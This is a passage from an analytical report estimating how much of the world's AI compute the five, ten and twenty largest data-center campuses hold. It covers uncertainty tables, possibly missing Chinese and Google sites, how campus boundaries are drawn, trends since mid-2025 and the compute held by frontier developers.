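| Independent errors at the five sites, 80% range | 10.9–14.0% |
| IT overhead of 1.35 or 1.00 at Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta | 11.8–13.0% |
| Unconfirmed buildings not yet open | 11.1% |
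| Chip sales growing 3.3 times a year instead of 2.5 | 11.5% |
| Chip designers that Epoch doesn't track have 10% of the world's compute | 11.2% |
| Chips take two quarters to enter service instead of one (world total about 31 million) | 15.6% |

The deployment lag affects these shares more than any other single assumption. In March, a lag of two quarters instead of one would have raised the top-ten share from 16 to 20 percent and the top-twenty share from 22 to 28 percent.

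Adding more campuses reduces the effect of errors at individual sites, but not of an error in the world total, because every share has the same denominator. If the total is 20 percent too high, the shares of the top five, ten and twenty campuses are all too low by the same proportion. Comparisons between shares are therefore much more reliable than the shares themselves. Whatever the world total was in March, the twenty largest campuses had about 1.35 times as much compute as the ten largest.

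The range of 8 to 22 percent is wider than any row in the table because it comes from Epoch's interval for coverage, which should reflect several errors at once, including errors shared by all the sites. If Epoch overestimated every campus by 20 percent, the top five's fraction of the listed compute would stay the same, and the whole error would be in the 46 percent coverage estimate. The values in the range are not equally likely, though. If the site estimates are right, a share near 8 percent would require a world total of about 60 million H100e, 50 percent more than sales growth suggests. A share near 22 percent would require about 22 million, little more than chipmakers had already sold by the end of 2025.

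## Would missing sites or different site boundaries change the answer?

The calculated shares depend on Epoch's list including the world's largest campuses and on each entry being a single place. On 31 March 2026, the listed sites had 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e, and the other 15 million were elsewhere. By early December, Epoch AI had raised its coverage to 46 percent, but the world total had also grown, and about 21 million H100e were still outside the listed sites.

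Only an unseen site larger than the tenth-largest campus, which had 210,000 H100e in March, would change the top-ten share.

### Could a giant campus be missing?

Epoch AI thinks it has missed few sites larger than the ones it knows, because its researchers looked for the largest first. Very large sites are also hard to hide. A campus with 500,000 H100e would need about 400 MW of IT power at Abilene's efficiency, or 630 MW at New Carlisle's. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so such a campus would cost $15 billion to $24 billion. Projects of that size need lenders, a power supply and usually permits, which tend to leave public evidence.

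The growth of the list provides a check on this argument. Excluding the test entry, the list grew from 56 sites in June to 99 by late November. If the earlier search had missed several very large campuses, the later one should have found some, but the six largest campuses in November were all already in the June data.

The later search found a site that belonged in the March top twenty. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), a campus in Inner Mongolia that ByteDance may own and use has had 123,000 H100e since December 2025. It would have ranked 16th in March. Adding it raises the top-twenty share from 21.8 to 22.1 percent and leaves the top-ten share unchanged.

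Both searches could have missed a site that never appears in news or permits, so a check from outside Epoch is more informative. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models about 5,000 facilities, ranked the ten largest AI data centers at the start of 2026. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), a newsletter's account of that ranking, mentions Google's sites around Omaha and Columbus, Meta's site in New Albany, and New Carlisle. Epoch has entries for all of these.

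The table shows how the March ranking would change if Epoch had missed campuses of 500,000 H100e each. Each added campus displaces the smallest campus in the top ten. The world total stays the same because it is based on chip sales, which already include the chips at any missed campus.

| Unseen campuses of 500,000 H100e | Top-ten total (H100e) | Top-ten share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,270,000 | 16.2% |
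| One | 3,560,000 | 17.6% |
| Three | 4,140,000 | 20.5% |
| Five | 4,610,000 | 22.8% |

This is a harsh test, because a campus of 500,000 H100e would have been the second-largest in the world in March. One unseen campus of this size would have little effect, and three would have about the same effect as assuming that chips take two quarters to enter service instead of one. Even with ten, the share would be only 25.7 percent. The top-five share would rise from 10.4 to 11.5 percent with one unseen campus, and to 13.3 percent with three or five.

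If the list is missing a very large campus, Google may well own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had around 5 million H100e. The Google sites in the June data had 0.94 million on 31 March. That leaves about 4 million elsewhere, more than a quarter of all the compute missing from the list. Some may be at older campuses that Google has refitted, since Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024.

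But Google seems to spread its chips widely, and its largest listed site in March had only 210,000 H100e. Amazon could also have missing sites, because its standard buildings have no cooling fans that a satellite could see.

### Huawei's Horinger campus

Outsiders know less about sites in China, where owners disclose less. The most detailed public study of a Chinese site is *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), in which two Epoch researchers examined Huawei's campus at Horinger, Inner Mongolia.

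The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The researchers excluded the North zone because its buildings have too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. That left four buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. In some satellite images the fans have colored "ghosts", a sign that they are turning, and one image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. The researchers concluded that three of the four buildings were running and expected the fourth to open by December.

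Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists only 170 MW for the three running buildings, partly because it multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use in the area.

Cottier and Bye converted power to chips by looking at which chips Huawei was selling as each building opened, assuming that chips take four months to enter service. They estimated that the campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e in total (90 percent interval 36,000 to 141,000). Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so this campus would have a little more than a tenth of them. That seems reasonable for one of the company's main sites.

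Horinger's total is about 7 percent of the 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 in August, or 5.5 percent of the newer figure of 1,475,000. Horinger has 14 percent of Colossus 2's IT power, but only about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. US export controls keep Huawei from matching Nvidia's chips, so a Chinese campus can use a very large amount of power and still have modest compute.

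Even at the top of its interval, Horinger would fall well short of the 210,000 H100e needed for the March top ten. In March it had only one building running, with 19,000 H100e.

Cottier and Bye also searched China's main data-center hubs and reviewed several of the largest candidates in depth. Of those, they thought only the VNET campus and Huawei's site at Wuhu were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch's records now list Wuhu at just 53,000 H100e, though it has more power than Horinger. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the June data, which listed Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at 130,000 H100e, unless Epoch has since lowered that estimate.

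### How many giant campuses could China have?

The supply of chips limits total compute, whether or not every site has been found. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. It thinks most of these chips are in China. The estimate excludes chips smuggled past US export controls.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled chips and chips from more of China's smaller designers. It estimates 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 of Chinese chips and 452,000 of smuggled chips, for a total of about 1.8 million. The smuggling figure is the least certain, with a 90 percent range of 193,500 to 1,345,000. The upper ends of all three ranges add up to about 3 million H100e.

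The table shows how many campuses each total could fill if every chip went to a giant site.

| Chips counted | Total H100e | Campuses of 500,000 | Campuses of 210,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | about 1.0 million | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| In China, with smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | 3 | 8 |
| Top of all three ChinaTalk ranges | 3.0 million | 6 | 14 |

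The real numbers must be far lower, because many companies own these chips and use them at many sites. A campus of 500,000 H100e would have had half of China's compute by Epoch's count, or 28 percent by ChinaTalk's. By comparison, New Carlisle, the largest campus in the world in March, had 3.4 percent of the world's compute. Smuggled chips are also poorly suited to a giant cluster, since Nvidia wouldn't service them. One unseen Chinese campus of this size is conceivable, but three or five are very unlikely.

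Recent news reports describe two gigawatt-scale Chinese projects. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that the AI developer Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it. At Horinger's efficiency, a full gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 H100e, which would have ranked about eighth in November. But filling the site with 910Cs would take about 630,000 chips, or 70 percent of all those Huawei had sold by the end of March. The source also said that Z.ai had several clusters with more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs provides less than 8,000 H100e.

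The other project belongs to DeepSeek, which plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). Epoch's projections for Horinger imply that each chip equals about 0.49 H100e, so DeepSeek's would total roughly 78,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek intends to use them for inference, and the timing depends on how fast Huawei can make them.

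Huawei's output will probably remain the constraint for some time. AI chips need a type of fast memory called HBM, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can avoid these limits by renting chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that this gives them access to about 1.03 million H100e (range 0.6 to 1.8 million), with projects in Southeast Asia contributing the most. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites the *South China Morning Post* for a similar 2026 figure and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be too high. Parekh (2026) reports in the industry newsletter *AI* that in November the US government and American AI companies moved to block China's access to smuggled chips,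 chips rented abroad and the outputs of American models.

The world total already includes rented chips, and the campuses that house them count wherever they are. But rented chips make Southeast Asia a more likely location than mainland China for a very large undetected campus, because operators in Southeast Asia can install Nvidia's latest chips. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance have in Johor, the Malaysian state where DayOne Nusajaya is also located. Epoch doesn't know who owns or uses the chips at Nusajaya.

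ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips in Malaysia for large training runs, because of the network delay between the two countries. The delay would be a problem if they split a run between China and Malaysia, but not if they ran all of it in Malaysia. A reader commented below the article that China's rules on exporting user data are probably the bigger obstacle.

### Google's linked campuses

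Even a complete list of buildings wouldn't settle which ones to count together. SemiAnalysis ranks both single campuses and groups of campuses joined by high-speed links. According to Data Center Richness, SemiAnalysis put Google's groups around Omaha and Columbus in the top two places in early 2026, and New Carlisle fourth. Epoch counts Google's campuses separately, and at the time it expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach a gigawatt.

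Adding up Google's sites in Epoch AI's June data gives about half a million H100e for each group:

| Omaha area | H100e | Columbus area | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs (East) | 160,000 | Columbus | 220,000 |
| Omaha | 140,000 | New Albany | 210,000 |
| Lincoln | 130,000 | Lancaster | 87,000 |
| Papillion | 80,000 | | |
| **Total** | **510,000** | **Total** | **517,000** |

Lincoln is the most debatable inclusion, because it is about 80 km from Omaha. Without it, the Omaha group would have 380,000 H100e.

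On 11 June, the largest single site among these seven ranked tenth in the world. If the sites had been counted as groups, Columbus would have ranked fourth, behind Prometheus, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, and Omaha would have tied with Abilene for fifth. The top-ten share would have risen by about two percentage points. The Columbus group would have replaced its own largest site in the top ten, and the Omaha group would have displaced a campus with 280,000 H100e.

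The same rule could apply to SpaceXAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis and to Amazon's two sites near each other in Mississippi. The table shows the top-ten share with and without these mergers. It uses an assumed world total of 24.7 million H100e on 11 June, which allows for chip sales in early 2026.

| Sites counted together | Top-ten share, 31 March | Top-ten share, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| None (Epoch's sites) | 16.2% | 17.9% |
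| Google's two groups | 17.4% | 20.1% |
| Google's groups, Memphis and Mississippi | 18.5% | 21.6% |

Epoch has since cut its June estimates for Prometheus and Pryor. Using the lower figures would reduce the June shares by one to two percentage points, but merging Google's groups would still add more than two.

Grouping explains only part of SemiAnalysis's ranking. By Epoch's figures, the Columbus group had 437,000 H100e in early January, just behind New Carlisle's 470,000. Lincoln wasn't open yet, so the Omaha group had only 237,000 and would have ranked about seventh.

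Part of the difference may be that SemiAnalysis includes ordinary cloud computing. It estimated that Google's Columbus sites had over 1 GW of capacity, with about 500 MW for AI. 437,000 H100e would need about 450 MW at the 970 H100e per megawatt that Epoch later listed for New Albany, so the two organizations roughly agree about the AI portion in Columbus. They probably disagree about Omaha. Epoch's June data included only an eastern site at Council Bluffs, so some of Google's unlisted chips could be at older buildings nearby.

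Both groups have grown since June. Epoch AI's *Google Columbus* (2026) lists 332,000 H100e at that site in September, slightly more than New Albany, so Columbus probably ranked ninth in November. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) lists 199,000 at the Omaha site. Using the latest figures for the other sites, the Columbus group has about 743,000 H100e and the Omaha group 569,000. Neither would have made the top five in late November, when Fairwater Atlanta was fifth with 769,000.

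### Training across campuses

Linked campuses might count as one for training because a developer can split a run between them. In a common method, each campus keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the campuses exchange and average their calculated changes so the copies stay identical.

Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are the clearest candidates for being counted as one site. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company describes them as parts of one Fairwater network. A signal in optical fiber covers the roughly 1,100 km between them in about 6 milliseconds, which is a short delay if a training step takes several seconds.

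The amount of data is a bigger problem. If a model had a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at two bytes each, a campus would have to send 2 terabytes per exchange, which would take 1.6 seconds on a link that carries 10 terabits per second. A developer could hide some of that time by sending results while the chips are still calculating, or could exchange results less often.

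According to Epoch AI, training across several campuses is uncommon today, and developers have demonstrated it only at a smaller scale than frontier training. A network between two sites may make a joint run possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has used all the chips at both sites to train one model.

If the two Fairwater sites counted as one, they would have had about 1,215,000 H100e in late November, second only to Colossus 2. Prometheus would have stayed in the top five, and the top-five share would have risen from 12.4 to 13.6 percent.

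But the two sites are still in separate places, so a power failure in Georgia wouldn't shut down the chips in Wisconsin, and an inspector would have to visit both. The link could also matter one month and not the next, since Microsoft can give the sites different work without moving any chips.

### Choosing a boundary

Epoch's campus is the most suitable unit for inspecting or guarding chips, because it is a place people can visit and usually has one owner or operator. The better unit for estimating the largest possible training run is the set of chips that one developer can use together over a fast network, which could be several campuses or only part of one.

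For regional risks, such as a storm or a local grid failure, location matters more than ownership. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes Google's four campuses in the area as spread across three counties, with the main one directly across the road from Meta's. Merging sites by owner would combine Google's distant campuses but still count its main campus separately from Meta's.

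Central Ohio would have about 1.5 million H100e in November if all of Prometheus were counted together with Google's three listed sites around Columbus, even without the nearby Amazon and Microsoft sites. That is slightly more than Colossus 2 alone but less than the 1.76 million at the two Colossus sites in Memphis. With sites grouped by region in this way, the five largest regions would hold at least 15 percent of the world's AI compute, compared with about 12 percent for the five largest campuses.

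## Is the share rising?

The share is probably rising a little, though the increase is about as large as the error in the estimates. The five largest campuses had around 10 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and about 12 percent in early December 2026. The ten largest went from 16 percent to between 18 and 21 percent. The largest campus has had roughly 3 or 4 percent since late 2024.

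### The record for one site

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the ten records set since August 2024 for compute at a single site, several of them by the same campuses. The record had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of another Epoch finding, gives the same rate for the whole world. The two headline rates suggest that the largest site's share hasn't changed.

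But the world growth figure includes the rush for chips in 2023. Since 2024, the world total has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, more slowly than compute at the largest site. If both rates continued, the largest site's share would rise by about a third every year.

The record's growth rate is too uncertain to support that conclusion. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that randomly changed each site's size and opening date, identified the record holders again and refitted the trend. In the middle 90 percent of the simulations, the record grew by a factor of 2.3 to 5.1 per year. The largest site's share would be falling slowly at the lowest of those rates and doubling every year at the highest.

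Epoch AI's later revisions removed two of the ten records. The June data showed Meta's Prometheus taking the lead in February 2026 and again in May, but Epoch AI now puts it at 419,000 H100e throughout that period, behind New Carlisle, so it never held the record. The trend has still held up. Extended to late November, it gives about 1.43 million H100e, close to the 1.475 million that Colossus 2 had.

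Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024. Based on chip sales, an estimated 3 or 4 million H100e were operating worldwide at the time, so Colossus 1 had about 3 percent of the total, while Colossus 2 has 3.8 percent.

### Why the power record grows more slowly

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is a factor of 2.3 a year, slower than the factor of 3.3 for compute.

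Better chips explain almost all of the gap between growth in power and growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. Multiplying the 2.3-fold growth in power by 1.4 gives 3.2, almost the whole growth in compute. In the copy of Epoch's data that Globaia (2026) published in September, Google's campus at Papillion, Nebraska, which held the compute record in August 2024, has about 420 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2.

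The power record for the largest site is also growing faster than the world's AI power, at 2.3 times a year against about 1.8. The world's AI compute is growing 2.5 times a year, but its power is growing more slowly because chips are becoming 40 percent more efficient each year. Comparing the power record directly with the world's compute would therefore wrongly suggest that the largest site's share is falling.

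### The shares since mid-2025

For each of the table's six dates, the campuses are ranked again by their latest estimates, and their compute is divided by the world total, assuming that chips enter use one quarter after they are sold. Most campus estimates come from the June data, but newer ones are used for campuses that Epoch has since revised or expanded, including all of the current top five. The March shares are therefore slightly lower than they would be with the June data alone.

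| Date | World total (H100e) | Top-ten total (H100e) | Top one | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 9.3 million | 1.38 million | 3.2% | 10.4% | 15% |
| 31 December 2025 | 16.0 million | 2.62 million | 2.9% | 10.5% | 16% |
| 31 March 2026 | 20.2 million | 3.22 million | 3.4% | 10.2% | 16% |
| 30 June 2026 | 25.9 million | 4.93 million | 4.3% | 13.6% | 19% |
| 16 September 2026 | 31.8 million | 5.8 million | 3.5% | 12.5% | 18% |
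| 3 December 2026 | 39 million | 7.0–8.0 million | 3.8% | 12.4% | 18–21% |

New Carlisle was the largest campus on the first three dates and Colossus 2 on the last three. The top-ten share for December is a range because it isn't clear which campuses rank seventh to tenth.

The last three world totals assume that chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year after the end of 2025. The September total can be partly checked. The sites listed in Globaia's copy had 13.9 million H100e at the start of that month, and two weeks later Epoch AI said its list covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Together these figures imply a world total of 31.7 million H100e, almost exactly the extrapolated figure. This doesn't test the chip sales data, because Epoch's coverage estimate rests on the same data.

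The shares barely moved until March 2026, then rose in the second quarter. They haven't clearly risen since.

### Is the increase larger than the error?

From the end of 2025 to December 2026, the top-five share rose by 19 percent of its original value. Errors at individual sites give each top-five total an 80 percent range of about ±12 percent. If the errors on the two dates were independent, the range for the change would be about ±17 percent, and the 19 percent rise only just exceeds that range. The top-ten share rose by between a tenth and a quarter, and the corresponding range is ±16 percent.

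The errors on the two dates aren't fully independent, because four campuses (New Carlisle, Fairwater Atlanta, Colossus 2 and Abilene) were in the top five both times. If Epoch overestimates one of them by the same percentage each time, the mistake affects the level of the share but hardly affects the trend.

The same is true of a constant error in the world total. Epoch AI says that most of its 90 percent intervals for chip sales extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which makes any single share very uncertain. But if Epoch always missed a tenth of the world's chips, every share in the table would be too high by the same proportion.

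Errors that change over time are a bigger problem. If sales had grown 3.3-fold a year in 2026 instead of 2.5-fold, the latest top-five share would be 11.5 percent. If they had only doubled, it would be 13 percent.

A change in the deployment lag could even reverse the trend. With a constant lag of two quarters, the top-ten share would have been 22 percent at the end of 2025 and 23 to 26 percent now, a similar pattern at a higher level. If the lag shortened from two quarters to one during 2026, the share would have fallen from 22 percent to between 18 and 21 percent. If it lengthened from one quarter to two, the share would have risen from 16 percent to between 23 and 26 percent. Nobody knows the industry's average lag, so either change is possible.

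### How steps create a trend

A campus opens one or more buildings at a time, while the world total grows by nearly 2 percent every week. A large campus's share therefore jumps when buildings open and then falls gradually until the next opening. New Carlisle had 3.5 percent of the world's AI compute when five buildings opened in March 2026. By mid-October its share had fallen to 2.0 percent, although it had lost no chips. Two more buildings then raised its share to about 2.3 percent.

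The sharpest rise in the data came in June 2026. Epoch AI dates the opening of the second half of Fairwater Atlanta to 14 June and an expansion that doubled Colossus 2 to 15 June. Together they added 937,000 H100e. The ten largest campuses' share of the world's AI compute rose from 16 percent on 13 June to almost 20 percent on 15 June.

Both dates are approximate, with a margin of error that Epoch puts at three months either way for record-holding sites and six months for others. If both expansions had opened in July, the top-ten share at the end of June would have been 15 percent instead of 19, and the share would have fallen slightly in the second quarter. This matters much less by September, when both campuses would have been running at full size either way.

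The mid-2025 starting point has the same problem. Epoch estimates that New Carlisle and Amazon's Madison campus in Mississippi both opened on 23 June 2025. If the series started on 22 June instead of 30 June, the top-ten share would start at 10 percent instead of 15 and would appear to have nearly doubled since.

### Missing sites and changing lists

Epoch AI keeps adding sites to its database, including some that had already been running for months. When the database launched on 4 November 2025, Epoch counted about 2.5 million H100e at 13 sites. By June 2026, its data showed about 3.1 million H100e at listed sites on that same date. Someone comparing totals published at different times would mistake the extra 0.6 million for growth.

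A top-ten share is less sensitive to additions, since most new entries are small. But the earlier the date, the smaller a campus could be and still make the top ten. The tenth-largest campus in mid-2025 had only about 62,000 H100e. Epoch leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, and some of those could have been larger than that in 2025, especially if their owners had refitted them with new chips. Adding four missing campuses of 100,000 H100e each would raise the mid-2025 share from 14.8 to 15.8 percent, which would remove most of the apparent increase in the second half of 2025. In late 2026, campuses of that size would be far too small to affect the result.

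The ranking can also change when Epoch divides a site differently. The June data had one entry for Lake Mariner in New York State. There are now two, one for Anthropic's part with 293,000 H100e and one for a part owned by the Emirati-backed company Core42 with 72,000. Neither part alone would displace New Albany, with 324,000, from the November ranking, but the two combined would.

Choosing campuses by their current rank can exaggerate the trend, even with perfect data, because the campuses that lead today do so because they grew quickly. Today's top five together had 9.2 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and have 12.4 percent now, a rise of a third. The table instead ranks the campuses again on each date, and the top five's share then rises by about a fifth.

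### Revisions, and the case of Zhangbei

An estimate can change a lot without any physical change at the site, as happened with Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing. The June data listed it at 130,000 H100e, which tied it for 14th place in March. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, updated in July, gives 32,000.

The new estimate assumes that the chips are Nvidia H20s, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export controls. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed. The campus has 169 MW of IT power, enough for about 213,000 H20s, but that gives only 190 H100e per megawatt. The old estimate implied about 770 per megawatt, similar to the figure for Amazon's Trainium2.

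This helps explain why the two Epoch researchers who studied Huawei's Horinger campus didn't list Zhangbei among the Chinese sites likely to match it. The March top-twenty share is almost unaffected, at 21.8 percent, because the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch added after June, has 123,000 H100e and takes Zhangbei's place. The two corrections offset each other by chance. If Epoch had made only one, the share would have moved by about 0.3 percentage points even though the chips themselves hadn't changed.

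Some revisions affect much larger campuses. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the site database, an industry expert told the researchers in April 2026 that they had wrongly counted five ordinary Meta data centers and a tent as part of the Prometheus campus. Removing them cut the estimate of its planned size from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

Epoch AI also revises the denominator, its estimate of the world total. The *Changelog* for its chip-ownership data describes an error, corrected in April, that had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice and inflated the total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent. The top-ten share for March is 16.2 percent with the corrected total but would have been 15.4 percent with the inflated one. Shares for different dates are best calculated from a single version of the database, since Epoch corrects past figures as well as current ones.

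### How good were the June projections?

The June analysis also projected each campus's future compute, which can now be compared with the estimates for late November.

| Campus | June projection (H100e) | Late November estimate (H100e) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 1,475,000 | +34% |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,000,000 | 1,019,000 | +2% |
| Prometheus | 1,000,000 | 770,000 | −23% |
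| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 990,000 | below 769,000 | −22% or worse |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | 818,000 | 0% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | 769,000 | +4% |

The projections were good for four of the six campuses if exceeding the target counts as a success, but the figures for the closest matches are partly projections themselves. Epoch AI hasn't confirmed that Abilene's last two buildings are open. New Carlisle was projected to reach its target size on 21 June, and the estimated date it did so is 19 October.

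Prometheus is a better test because drone video showed which of its tents were running. In June, Epoch AI expected the campus to have 840,000 H100e by 26 August, but on 31 August it had 536,000, about a third less. Epoch now expects it to approach a million only in July 2027 and to reach its full 1.16 million a year later.

Cedar Rapids is harder to judge. QTS, the company building it, had said it would finish the first phase in late 2026, and Epoch AI assumed 15 November. The campus isn't in the late-November top five, so it had at most 769,000 H100e. The first phase may not have opened, but even if it opened on time, it would rank only about seventh. On 30 October Epoch also changed its assumption about the chips, adding 202,000 of Nvidia's B300s to the plan. These equal about 511,000 H100e and are exactly what the first phase's 448 MW would support.

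The projection errors nearly canceled out. The five largest projections in the table total 4.91 million H100e, and the actual top five campuses had 4.85 million. If none of the unconfirmed buildings are open, the actual total was 4.33 million, 12 percent below the projection.

Earlier forecasts were right about size but too optimistic about dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, which was close. It also forecast when five campuses would probably pass 1 GW of facility power. By its current estimates, New Carlisle reached 1 GW in March 2026 instead of January, Colossus 2 in June instead of February, and Abilene in November instead of July. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus, forecast for March and May, were still below 1 GW in late November, even at a peak PUE of 1.4.

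Delays like these reduce a campus's share even if it reaches its planned size. The world's total compute is growing by about a quarter every three months, so a campus that opens three months late starts with a share a fifth smaller than if it had opened on time.

### What the next giant campuses would do

In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids and then Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to bring the record for largest site back to its trend around the turn of the year.

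The table shows how this would change the largest campus's share. It uses Epoch's newer estimates for the campuses and starts from a world total of 39 million H100e on 3 December 2026. One column assumes the world total triples each year, and the other assumes it grows 2.5-fold each year.

| Date | Largest campus | H100e | Share if the world triples yearly | Share at 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
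| 3 December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 25 February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.82 million | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 30 September 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.82 million | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| 15 November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 2.25 million | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 1 January 2028 | Hyperion | 4.25 million | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 13 May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.53 million | 2.4% | 3.1% |

If the world total tripled every year, the largest campus's share would halve by the autumn of 2027. Hyperion would then temporarily restore most of the lost share.

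The Cedar Rapids campus is no longer expected to raise the record by much. Until October, Epoch AI projected 3.67 million H100e there, which would have been 3.3 percent of the world total in November 2027. It now projects 2.25 million, about half of what its June trend implies for that date.

Hyperion's date is also doubtful, because Epoch's projection has all nine buildings starting together on 1 January 2028, although a real campus would fill up gradually. If the same capacity arrived six months late, Hyperion would open with 1.9 percent of the world's compute instead of 3.3 percent.

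Most giant projects face this risk. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build only half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW and that only half of those will reach their planned power, so a quarter of the planned power will be used. That is too pessimistic for the campuses in the table, since builders have already started work on all of them, whereas Uptime counts every proposal. But it suggests that more projects will fall short of expectations than exceed them, as Colossus 2 did.

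New projects could also surpass the known ones, but there isn't much time for that because a large campus usually takes around two years to build. A site that will set a record in early 2028 is probably under construction now and visible from above. The largest site Epoch AI knows of, Fairwater Wisconsin, would have 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the power record kept doubling every ten months, the record would be about 4,000 MW by then.

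The top five's share, now 12.4 percent, looks steadier. Hyperion, Cedar Rapids, Google's Goodnight campus, Stargate UAE and Colossus 2 would together have about 12.3 million H100e on 1 January 2028, based on the June projections for Goodnight and Stargate UAE. That would be 10 percent of the world's AI compute if the total triples every year, or 12 percent if it grows 2.5 times a year.

### Rising or flat?

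The best argument that the share is rising comes from growth in 2026. Between the end of March and early December, the world added about 19 million H100e, and the top-five total grew by 2.8 million, or 15 percent of the new compute. The top five held 10 percent of the world total at the start of that period. The record for a single site has also grown faster than the world total since 2024, and Colossus 2 has kept up with that trend.

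The share may be flat because the companies building the largest campuses are also building many medium-sized ones. Meta owns Prometheus, with 770,000 H100e, but it also has campuses at Aiken, Los Lunas, Gallatin and Sarpy with a combined 473,000. None of the four is close to the top ten. Sites like these add to total compute, so the largest campuses' share can stay flat even as those campuses grow.

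The known biases also mostly exaggerate the rise, because older campuses missing from the data make the mid-2025 share too low and counting buildings that may not have opened makes the latest share too high. Without the unconfirmed buildings at Abilene, New Carlisle and Prometheus, the top five would have 11.1 percent of the world's compute, compared with 10.5 percent at the end of 2025, a difference well within the error.

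The data fit a flat or slowly rising share better than a rapid increase. The world's AI compute grew roughly fourfold between June 2025 and December 2026, while the top-five share was between 10 and 14 percent on all six dates in the series.

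## How much of the frontier developers' compute, and of their training, is at these campuses?

At the end of 2025, the ten largest campuses held at most about 42 percent of the compute used by five frontier developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI). The share was probably between 25 and 40 percent, well above the campuses' 16 percent share of all AI compute. Nobody can calculate the share of these developers' training compute at the campuses, because developers rarely disclose where they train their models. In mid-2026, about 30 listed sites were large enough to have hosted a training run as big as the largest known.

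### How much compute the five developers use

The table gives median estimates, in H100e, from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). They cover all the chips a developer can use, including idle ones.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
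| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| **Total** | **1,466,000** | **6,127,000** | |

If chips take one quarter to enter service, the five developers' total for 2025 is 38 percent of the 16 million H100e that were operational worldwide. If chips take two quarters, the world total falls to 12 million. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta also fall, because they start from the chips that Google and Meta had bought, and the five developers' share rises to about 47 percent.

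OpenAI's figure has the best evidence behind it. The company disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI meant IT power. To convert power to chips, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added the same mix of chips each year as Nvidia was selling. It also made a separate estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which gives 1.64 million H100e, 6 percent less than the estimate from power. For 2024, the estimate from the cloud bill is about 30 percent higher than the one from power.

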